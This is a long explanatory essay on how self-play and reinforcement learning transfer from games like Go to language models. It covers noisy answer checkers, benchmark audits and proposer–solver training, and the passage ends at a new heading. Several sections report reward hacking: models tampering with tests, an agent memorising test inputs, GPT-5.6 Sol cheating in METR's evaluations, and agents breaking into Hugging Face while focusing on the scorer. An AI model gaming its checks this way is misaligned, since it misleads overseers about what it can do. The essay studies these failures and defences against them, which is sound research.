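Language has far more possible moves than Go, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. A typical Go position has 250 legal moves, so there are about 62,500 ways to play the next two. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ways to write the next two tokens, and two tokens rarely complete a thought. However, a pretrained model gives almost all of these continuations a negligible probability, so a search could ignore most of them.

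Programs have also learned games without using all the features in the table. Samuel's program learned mostly from a substitute for winning, and MuZero searched without the exact rules. So a program can make progress without one of the features, but a bad substitute for one can damage another. If the rules of Go had sometimes given the win to the wrong player, for example, AlphaZero's value network would have learned those errors and made its search worse.

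### When practice can't be simulated

*DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) gives the example of a robot looking for the exit of an unfamiliar building. If the robot planned by predicting what its camera would see, it would have to estimate the likelihood of every possible video frame for hundreds of frames ahead. Programs at the time had trouble predicting more than a few frames. The article suggests a more abstract model that predicts what kinds of things can happen, leaving out details such as the colour of the bathroom tiles.

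MuZero later showed that planning with such a simplified model can work, but MuZero could correct its model by playing as many real games as it needed. A robot tests its predictions much more slowly, and its mistakes can damage things.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) extends the objection to most skilled work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to get better at their tests without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

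Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work step by step. He compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A model trained on strategy advice for the board game Dominion learns to write convincing advice, which is a different skill from winning. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

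Reed also argues that developers can't simulate the missing practice. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that people reveal what they want in a market only when they make real choices, and concludes that some of the information about a product's success doesn't exist before it goes on sale. This goes further than Sutton's objection that any simulator is tiny compared with the world, because even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would lack that information.

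Reed admits that his claim about the data AI companies hold is partly a guess. His argument also depends on how far skills transfer. If practising mathematics and code makes a model better at negotiating, the model will need less practice at negotiation itself. Reed has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning generalises this way, but that is weaker than having evidence that it doesn't.

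A model might also learn quickly on the job, which would make earlier practice less important. Reed replies that researchers, human or automated, would need a varied set of real problems to find out whether one method of learning on the job was better than another. He expects superintelligence to depend on companies using AI throughout the economy and collecting data on the results, which takes far longer than self-play, but he doesn't conclude that it is impossible. AlphaZero could skip collecting such data because its training games and matches followed the same rules.

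## Is an answer checker or a test suite as reliable as the rules of a game?

AlphaZero's training could never reward a lost game as a win, because the rules define winning. A checker for mathematics or code, however, can be wrong in two ways. It can accept wrong work (a false positive), such as a faulty program that passes its tests, or reject correct work (a false negative), such as an answer of 0.5 when the answer key lists 1/2.

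*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker by its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. Both rates usually concern only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as correct.

The rules of a game have false-positive and false-negative rates of zero. The nearest thing to a checker error in AlphaGo Zero's training was resigning a winnable game, and DeepMind could measure how often this happened by playing some games to the end. A developer who doubts a test suite usually has no definitive result to check it against.

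### When most of the rewarded programs are wrong

Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs for a set of hard problems and 1% of them are correct. The tests accept every correct program and 2% of the wrong ones. Then 100 correct programs and 198 wrong ones pass, so about two thirds of the rewarded programs are wrong.

On an easier set, where half the programs are correct, the same tests would accept 5,000 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, so only 2% of the rewards would go to wrong programs. The tests are therefore least reliable on the problems the model can hardly solve, which are also the ones it has most to learn from.

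GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the hard problems are all equally difficult, about 79% of groups of eight attempts contain no accepted program. Most of the other groups contain exactly one, and two times in three that accepted program is wrong. GRPO still makes every token in it more likely.

Whether this ruins the training depends on what the accepted wrong programs have in common. If they have nothing in common, the model can't learn to produce them, because similar wrong programs fail 98% of the time. The average reward is 1 for a correct program and 0.02 for a wrong one. The difference, 0.98, is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates (wrong programs accepted and correct programs rejected). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that random errors multiply the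 learning signal by this number. At 0.98, the model should learn almost as fast as it would with perfect tests.

But suppose all 198 wrong programs use the same shortcut, and the shortcut always passes. It then earns as much as a correct solution. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this case mathematically. They call the wrong share of the accepted answers the hacked share, and they derive the condition under which training increases it. In the simplest version, the model chooses among three kinds of program (correct, shortcut and rejected) and has one adjustable score for each. Their equation then reduces to:

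dz/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

- q is the hacked share.
- z is the logarithm of q / (1 − q), which rises whenever q rises.
- p is the share of all programs that the tests accept.
- t is training time.

The hacked share grows if q is above one half. In the example, q is 0.66, so the model starts with almost two shortcuts for every correct program, and it learns fastest from whatever it produces most often. Correct programs also become more common at first, since they earn reward too. Once shortcuts make up a little over half of everything the model writes, further training makes correct programs rarer, while the average reward keeps rising.

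A real language model uses the same weights for every kind of answer, so the threshold needn't be one half. Learning to write correct programs may also make the shortcut less likely and so shrink the hacked share. Moya and colleagues also assume a checker that never changes and never rejects correct work.

### What audits of checkers found

According to Gupta and Joshi, when checkers that compare answers by fixed rules accept a mathematics answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time. But they reject, on average, between 7% and 14% of correct mathematics answers, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. A checker can reject a correct answer just because it is written differently from the key. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key.

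Tests for code accept wrong work more often. When researchers expanded HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software projects, an automated search found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks it tried. Ordinary attempts would wrongly pass less often, because the search was looking for such fixes, but reinforcement learning also searches for whatever passes.

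Three audits in 2026 examined benchmarks that developers had used to compare the best models:

| Benchmark | Problems examined | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731, the whole public set | about 30% |
| FrontierMath | 350, the whole set | 42% |

Before SWE-bench Verified was released in 2024, three experts reviewed each problem to remove faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems. About 82 were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark even if all the unexamined problems are sound. Most of the faults caused the tests to reject correct fixes. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct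 fix that used another name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

False negatives like these can reward a model for remembering the original software instead of solving the problem. The fixes are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on its knowledge of the software's release notes. A model that remembered the software could pass that problem's tests even though a correct solution to the problem as described could fail, so training on such problems would reinforce remembering.

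OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. This time, some tests could reject correct fixes and others could accept incomplete ones. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little, while the automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

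The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may have been good guesses at unstated requirements, but the score doesn't distinguish these from incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied existing solutions.

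Answer checkers in mathematics can also be wrong, even when experts write the questions. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the original problems in FrontierMath for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported a month later that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores then rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. The rise suggests that the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

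Training sets are much larger than these benchmarks, so each training problem probably gets less inspection. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct.

### Reward hacking in training on code

A checker with a high error rate can still train a model well. In one experiment in the survey, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned reward and correct ones earned none. Its score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Reversing half of the rewards stopped the learning, as the formula predicts, since 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 is zero. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

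When researchers changed a checker so that it accepted any answer containing a particular word, the model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered checker. In a similar test, the model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. So a false positive is most harmful when the model can find it and reproduce it reliably, and the checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether it can.

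*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models learn to cheat when they can. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the answer was a small program that came with its own test. A model could solve the puzzle or tamper with the task so that the test passed anyway. The researchers could check the arithmetic separately, so they always knew which had happened.

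Two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the other six on worked examples from a stronger model, o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They used a common filter, keeping only the 15,599 examples that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, contained cheating. After further reinforcement learning, one model cheated on 96.3% of problems, and models that had been solving puzzles correctly stopped doing so. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even though it was trained on the same examples. These were small models with an unusually easy opportunity to cheat, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often commercial systems would. But they show that cheating that is rare at first can become very common once a checker rewards it.

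*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 larger software tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system core. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their code until it passed. Hidden tests then combined the same features as a user would. In a database task, for example, the visible tests checked each type of query separately, and a hidden test used several types together.

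Nearly every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks also produced large gaps.

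Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That seems too broad, because an agent that tries honestly but fails to make its features work together also produces a gap, and weaker models had larger gaps. At the other extreme, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. In both cases, the visible tests greatly overstated how well the software worked.

### Three estimates for one model

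Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks and normally counts a run that breaks the rules as a failure.

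For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored it:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

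METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the runs removed all data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. Other benchmark results led METR to believe that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, so the highest figure is probably misleading. METR also investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It found that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

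A Go program can't cheat like this in training because it can only choose among legal moves. A coding agent needs broad access to a computer to do its work, and this can include access to the system used to grade it.

### Better tests and outside checks

Developers can repair many of these faults. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, false positives in the tests for a set of short programming problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points, yet accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. The researchers looked at 16 sample programs per problem to predict which tests would accept wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. In another study, stricter graders for agents cut the rate of successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

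Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. When language models wrote stricter tests to repair one set of coding tasks, 61.9% of those tests rejected the known correct fix, so the repair replaced false positives with false negatives. This may still be an improvement, since a model can't learn to exploit a rejection, but it learns less than it could have.

Developers can also hold some tests back, as Zhao and colleagues did. If the model's score rises on the training tests but not on the hidden ones, it is learning something other than the task. The hidden tests have to stay out of the reward, or the model will start learning to pass those as well.

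In theory, too, a check from outside the reward is necessary. Moya and colleagues compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. If the checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, training produces the same record of prompts, answers and rewards, so no analysis of that record alone can tell them apart. Someone has to audit a sample of accepted answers by other means. They used such audits to correct the training of a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell, and this reversed the decline.

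Audits may have to be frequent. One experiment trained a model with a deliberately faulty checker and periodically switched to a fully reliable one. Switching every ten training steps helped when the fault had only stalled progress, but preventing a collapse required switching every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded.

A formal specification states exactly what counts as correct, and a proof checker can apply it without the gaps of a test suite, which leaves much less to exploit. But the specification itself may be wrong. An audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove. Epoch AI had an AI system write 18 of the 68 formal problem statements it assembled, and warned that errors might remain because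 its staff were not experts in the formal language.

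## What takes the place of the opponent?

A reliable checker can determine whether a model solved a problem, but it can't supply the next one. In self-play, the next problem comes from an opponent that improves along with the program.

A fixed set of problems works like a fixed opponent. With GRPO, a model learns as little from a group of attempts that all succeed as from a group that all fail. If the model solves each problem 5% of the time, all the attempts fail in about two thirds of its groups of eight, and at 95% they all succeed in about two thirds. The model learns most between those success rates, so it needs new problems as it improves.

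In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent also gives training a definite target, the minimax strategy.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the average of past play

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the minimax strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. This strategy averages zero points against every opponent.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program trains each new version to beat the one before it. If the first version always plays rock, the second will always play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, but the fourth is identical to the first.

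Fictitious play avoids this by having each player choose, in every round, the best reply to the opponent's whole history, with all past rounds counting equally. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' average play converges to minimax strategies.

The table shows two players who both start with rock and keep their last move if two moves are equally good. Their histories are always identical, so one set of counts describes both. The last column gives the average score of an opponent who knew the proportion of each move and chose the best reply.

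| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 46 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 0.13 |
| 14,851 | 5,050 | 4,851 | 4,950 | 0.007 |

The players never stop cycling. They play paper three times, then scissors six times, rock nine times, and so on. But each run is only three rounds longer than the one before, so each new run is a smaller fraction of all the rounds played, and the overall frequency of each move approaches one third. The average converges even though the latest move is always as easy to beat as before. Robinson's guarantee therefore doesn't automatically extend to a training method that keeps only its latest version.

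Go is simpler in that both players see the whole board, so a perfect player doesn't need to randomise, and the labelling procedure for Nim would in principle solve the game. But a neural network only approximates that solution, and imperfect players can still form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Spinning tops, leagues and defeats at Go

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Its height represents overall strength, and its width represents how much of this cycling occurs at that strength. The top is narrow at both ends because very weak strategies lose to nearly everything and the best ones beat nearly everything. In the wide middle, many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. A program that trains against a single opponent can keep cycling through these strategies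 without getting stronger, whereas one that has to beat a large and varied population is pushed to improve.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that trained against such a population, called a league. The main agents played against themselves and earlier versions, and more often against those that still beat them. The league also included exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in the other agents and didn't have to play well in general. AlphaStar was eventually rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its designers started the training from human games and had to build this variety of opponents themselves.

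Go programs became superhuman without a league, but self-play left them with exploitable weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The first won more than 99% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early under the computer scoring rules. Human amateurs could easily beat this adversary but lost to KataGo, so the three formed a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

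A later adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo still rated it as safe. One of the researchers, an amateur Go player, learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

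In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. New adversaries won 91% of games against a KataGo network trained on hand-made examples of the attack, 81% against one trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against a program with a different kind of network.

The convergence theorem assumes that players find exact best replies, so these defeats don't contradict it. A network trained by self-play mostly sees positions that its own copies produce. If every copy misjudges large rings in the same way, none of them learns to attack one. Language models that write their own problems run the same risk, because the model that writes a problem usually has the same weaknesses as the model that solves it.

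### Brown's objection to self-play in mathematics

Brown accepts that self-play leads to minimax play in two-player zero-sum games, but he told Latent Space in 2025 that this is the wrong target elsewhere. Minimax play guarantees only that a player won't lose on average. Players clearly want that in chess and Go, but it is already debatable in poker, where a minimax player wins less from weak opponents than one who exploits their mistakes. Similarly, someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

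Outside these games, Brown considers such a defensive strategy useless. He expects self-play of this kind in mathematics to produce "really weird behavior".

Suppose one model writes problems, another solves them, and the writer scores a point whenever the solver fails. The writer's best strategy is to ask for the prime factors of enormous numbers, or to write questions that make no sense. The solver then fails every time and learns nothing, which is not what the designers wanted, even though both models may be playing the game perfectly well.

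Researchers have therefore mostly changed the rules of the contest. Some keep two opposed players. In debate, for example, two models argue before a judge, but someone still has to decide who won. The more common approach is proposer–solver self-play, in which the proposer earns the most reward for problems that the solver sometimes gets right. This game isn't zero-sum, so Robinson's theorem doesn't apply to it, and only experiments can show whether it works.

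### One round of proposer–solver training

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one language model in both roles. A round has four steps:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a different one.
2. A computer checks that the problem is valid and works out the answer.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and the computer marks each attempt.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both roles. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns reward for suitable difficulty.

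The problems are about short Python programs. Suppose the proposer writes a program that reverses a list and doubles each number, with the list [3, 1] as input. The computer runs it and gets [2, 6]. The solver may have to predict this output from the program and the input, or find an input that produces the output. In a third kind of task, the solver sees some inputs and outputs and has to write the program, which the computer then tests on examples the solver hasn't seen.

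*Absolute Zero* sets the proposer's reward at 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that is highest at a rate of one half. With eight attempts, the two rewards are:

| Successes out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero*: 1 − s, or 0 at either end | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
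| *R-Zero*: 1 − 2\|s − ½\| | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Here s is the success rate. The first reward favours problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, and the second favours those it gets right half the time. Under the first reward, almost impossible problems usually receive nothing because all eight attempts fail. A problem that the solver gets right with probability p receives (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸ on average, which is highest when p is about 0.26.

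GRPO is also most likely to get a training signal from a problem when the model solves it half the time. A group of eight attempts gives no signal if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is less than 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1, and 92% when p is 0.01.

The difficulty should rise by itself. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applies the method to models that answer questions by searching, explains that the proposer gets less reward for simple questions as the solver improves, so the proposer moves on to harder ones.

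### Where the correct answers come from

*Absolute Zero* gets the answer to each problem by running a program, so nobody has to solve the problem first. This limits it to problems about programs that a computer can run and that give the same result every time. The researchers run each program twice to check that its result doesn't change.

A proof checker allows a stronger test. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a formal specification of what a program must do for every permitted input. The solver writes a program with a proof, and a verifier accepts it only if the proof shows that the program meets the specification. The verifier sometimes rejects correct programs because it can't check their proofs. The paper therefore uses a form of expert iteration that trains only on accepted programs and doesn't penalise rejected ones.

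The proposer isn't trained. It is given earlier problems, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's success rate, and prompted to write a new one at a chosen level. A second check removes invalid specifications, but it doesn't test whether a specification is worth meeting. For example, a specification that lets a program return any number would pass.

The solver was a model with 3 billion parameters. After training that started from 274 specifications derived from human-written problems, it solved 25.3% of a separate set on the first attempt. The same model trained only on the original problems solved 11.0%. On another set, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 9.6 times, but that ratio comes from a test in which training on the original problems alone reached only 3.8%, so it overstates the usual gain.

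*R-Zero* has the solver answer each mathematics question ten times and treats the most common answer as correct, rather than running a program or checking a proof. The method can therefore use any question with a short answer, but it has two problems.

First, the success rate in the proposer's reward now measures only how often the solver's answers agree with each other. If the solver gives one wrong answer five times and another wrong answer five times, the proposer earns the full reward. Huang and colleagues keep only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, partly to remove badly written questions, but a question with this five-five split would pass the filter.

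Second, the voted answers get worse as the questions get harder. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, measured against a stronger model. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar fall, from 72% to 61%, for a system that asks questions about images. In *AERO* (2026), voting was right only 35% of the time by the fifth round, compared with 51% for a method in which the model re-examines its own answers.

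A fall to 63% could still be harmful, even though Qwen2.5-7B learned well when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of its questions. Those errors were imposed from outside, whereas voting errors are the mistakes the model already tends to make. If six of ten attempts contain the same mistake, training rewards those six and makes the mistake more common. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training on majority votes improved a model at first and then made it collapse. Removing questions on which the model's answers disagreed delayed the collapse.

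For open-ended tasks, *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role, which raises the separate problem of whether the judge can be trusted.

### When the gains stop

*R-Zero* gives the clearest record of a decline. A 0.6B model reached its best mathematics score after one round and then got worse, while a 4B model improved for three rounds before declining. All the models eventually declined, though the larger ones took longer.

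Most of the improvement also came early. The project page for *R-Zero* gives these average mathematics scores:

| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Trained on questions from an untrained proposer | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| After round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| After round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| After round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

The first round accounts for 84% of the 4B model's total gain and 76% of the 8B model's. In Go, AlphaGo Zero was still getting stronger after millions of games.

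Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) name two causes in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. One is drift, in which a model reinforces its own errors. The other is a loss of variety, in which a proposer, limited to what it learned in pretraining, settles on familiar kinds of problem.

A proposer can also earn its reward by repeating itself. If one question has the right difficulty, fifty versions of it with different numbers probably do too. *R-Zero* groups similar questions in each batch and penalises each question in proportion to the size of its group. Removing this penalty lowered the 4B model's average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8, erasing about half of its gain from training.

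Variety mattered in *Absolute Zero* as well. Showing the proposer earlier problems and asking for something different added 3.0 points to a 7B model's overall score, while training the proposer to find the right difficulty added only 1.4. The model gained 7.0 points in total, so four fifths of the gain would have come without training the proposer. *Reproducing Absolute Zero*, a smaller outside replication, fits this finding. The solver's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 rounds of training, even though the proposer's reward stayed low until round 180.

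### CompassPlay and the value of a problem

Two problems can be equally hard but not equally useful for training. If a model fails half the time at adding long columns of numbers and half the time at choosing a method of proof, a reward based on difficulty is the same for both.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure directly how useful a problem is. Training on a solved problem moves the solver's weights in some direction. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one that would make the solver better at a set of reference problems. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

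The researchers repeated the coding experiment from *Absolute Zero* with a 7B model, changing only the proposer's reward. Average accuracy was:

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Usefulness | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The difficulty reward accounted for less than a fifth of the gain in coding and none of the gain in mathematics. The version without a reward was run only once, so small differences from it mean little, but the pattern agrees with the original experiment. A solver can learn a great deal from practicing on valid problems, even if the proposer hasn't been trained to challenge it.

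The better result depended on 32 reference problems with known solutions, which reintroduced some human guidance about what to learn. To avoid this in theorem proving, the researchers gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, and based its reward on how similar training on its proposal was to training on that proof. By round 75, 96% of the proposer's eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem, many with only the names changed. Under a difficulty reward, the rate had fallen below 1% by round 40. The researchers then multiplied the similarity reward by a measure of how different the new theorem was, which suppressed the copying. The corrected method proved as many target theorems as the difficulty reward had after 150 rounds, using 40% less computing time.

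AlphaProof takes another route to relevant practice by generating variants of the problem it is trying to solve.

### Tasks found by exploring

A model that writes a problem about a program can check it by running the program, but when a model invents a task for an agent, such as moving an object in a simulated house or changing a playlist in an app, it may have no way to check whether the task is possible.

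In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores first and then carries out its own task. The system saves the final state of the environment, and the solver succeeds if it reaches a matching state. Every task is possible because the proposer has already completed it. However, the proposer can't set a task it is unable to complete, whereas a person can ask for something that nobody has yet managed.

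The proposer can also mark intermediate steps, and a solver that fails the task earns partial reward for the steps it completes. If all eight attempts fail but some get further than others, the solver can still learn from them through GRPO.

With these methods, 4B agents scored 18.7 points higher than an earlier self-play system on household tasks and 7.2 points higher on simple science experiments. On tasks in simulated apps, a 30B agent succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% for one trained on human-written tasks. People had spent five months creating the data for that environment, so getting this close without their tasks is a practical gain.

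### SPIRAL: language models with a real opponent

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) brought the opponent back by training language models to play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. All three are two-player zero-sum games with exact rules, so scoring them requires no answer key. The researchers aimed to improve general reasoning, and they tested the models on mathematics and science questions unrelated to the games.

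One model plays both sides, but the first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage. Suppose the first player averages +0.3 points and the second −0.3. If results are measured against the shared average of zero, every win counts the same, and the model gets credit for moving first. The researchers kept a separate average for each side, so in this example a win, worth 1 point, counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

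After 400 steps of self-play, a 4B model's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and an 8B model's from 39.5% to 49.6%. Training the 4B model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score only to 39.7%. Training against fixed opponents also worked less well than self-play, as it did in backgammon.

Surprisingly, playing noughts and crosses can improve a model's mathematics. Liu and colleagues found habits such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values in both the game reasoning and the mathematics. The model may have carried these habits over from the game. Another possibility is that almost any reinforcement learning encourages a newly pretrained model to reason at length before it answers. The results partly fit this explanation. A Llama model already trained to follow instructions gained only 2.0 points, but a model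 already trained on reasoning problems still improved. The experiment shows that competition can bring out useful reasoning, but small games are an unlikely source of new mathematical knowledge.

### Against training on human problems

The most direct comparison with AlphaZero is whether self-made problems train a model better than human ones. The results so far are mixed:

| Method | Model | Self-made problems | Human problems |
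|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero*, coding | 7B | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| *Absolute Zero*, mathematics | 7B | 39.1 | 45.8 |
| *Absolute Zero*, both | 8B Llama | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| *R-Zero*, nine tests | 4B | 48.2 | 54.3 |
| *R-Zero*, nine tests | 8B | 53.7 | 56.0 |
| *Explorer-Zero*, app tasks | 30B | 59.7 | 62.7 |

For the 7B model, the column for human problems gives the best score among several competitors, which started from different versions of the same model. *Absolute Zero* also had the best average across coding and mathematics, 50.4 compared with 48.6. But most of its competitors had trained on only one of the two subjects, which puts them at a disadvantage in that average. The Llama comparison is fairer because both models started from the same model, and the one trained on human problems scored slightly higher.

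The *R-Zero* figures come from Yu and colleagues, who compared it with a model trained on 232,000 questions collected from the web. Training on self-made questions improved scores about half as much as training on the web questions at 4B, and about 60% as much at 8B. Yu and colleagues then gave the self-play system 5% of the web questions, both as examples for the proposer and as practice for the solver. The 8B model's score rose to 56.7, slightly above that of the 8B model trained on all the web questions. The 4B model reached 50.7, still well below the 4B model trained on all of them.

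None of these self-taught language models has far outperformed models trained on human problems, even though they all started from human text, a considerable advantage over starting from random weights. AlphaGo Zero did start from random weights, and it far outperformed Go programs trained on human games.

The experiments are too small to rule out gains that continue indefinitely. *Propose, Solve, Verify* took about 24 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, and a run of *CompassPlay* used about 95 processor-hours. In *Absolute Zero*, larger models gained more, with the overall score rising by 5.7 points at 3B, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. On tasks like those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, when the smallest had levelled off. But larger models may also start with more unused ability for practice to bring out, so this trend doesn't show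 that the gains would continue indefinitely.

Self-made and human-written problems can also be used one after the other. In all three of *Explorer-Zero*'s environments, agents that began with self-play and then trained on human-written tasks did better than agents that trained on the human-written tasks alone.

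## Can unfinished reasoning be scored like a board position?

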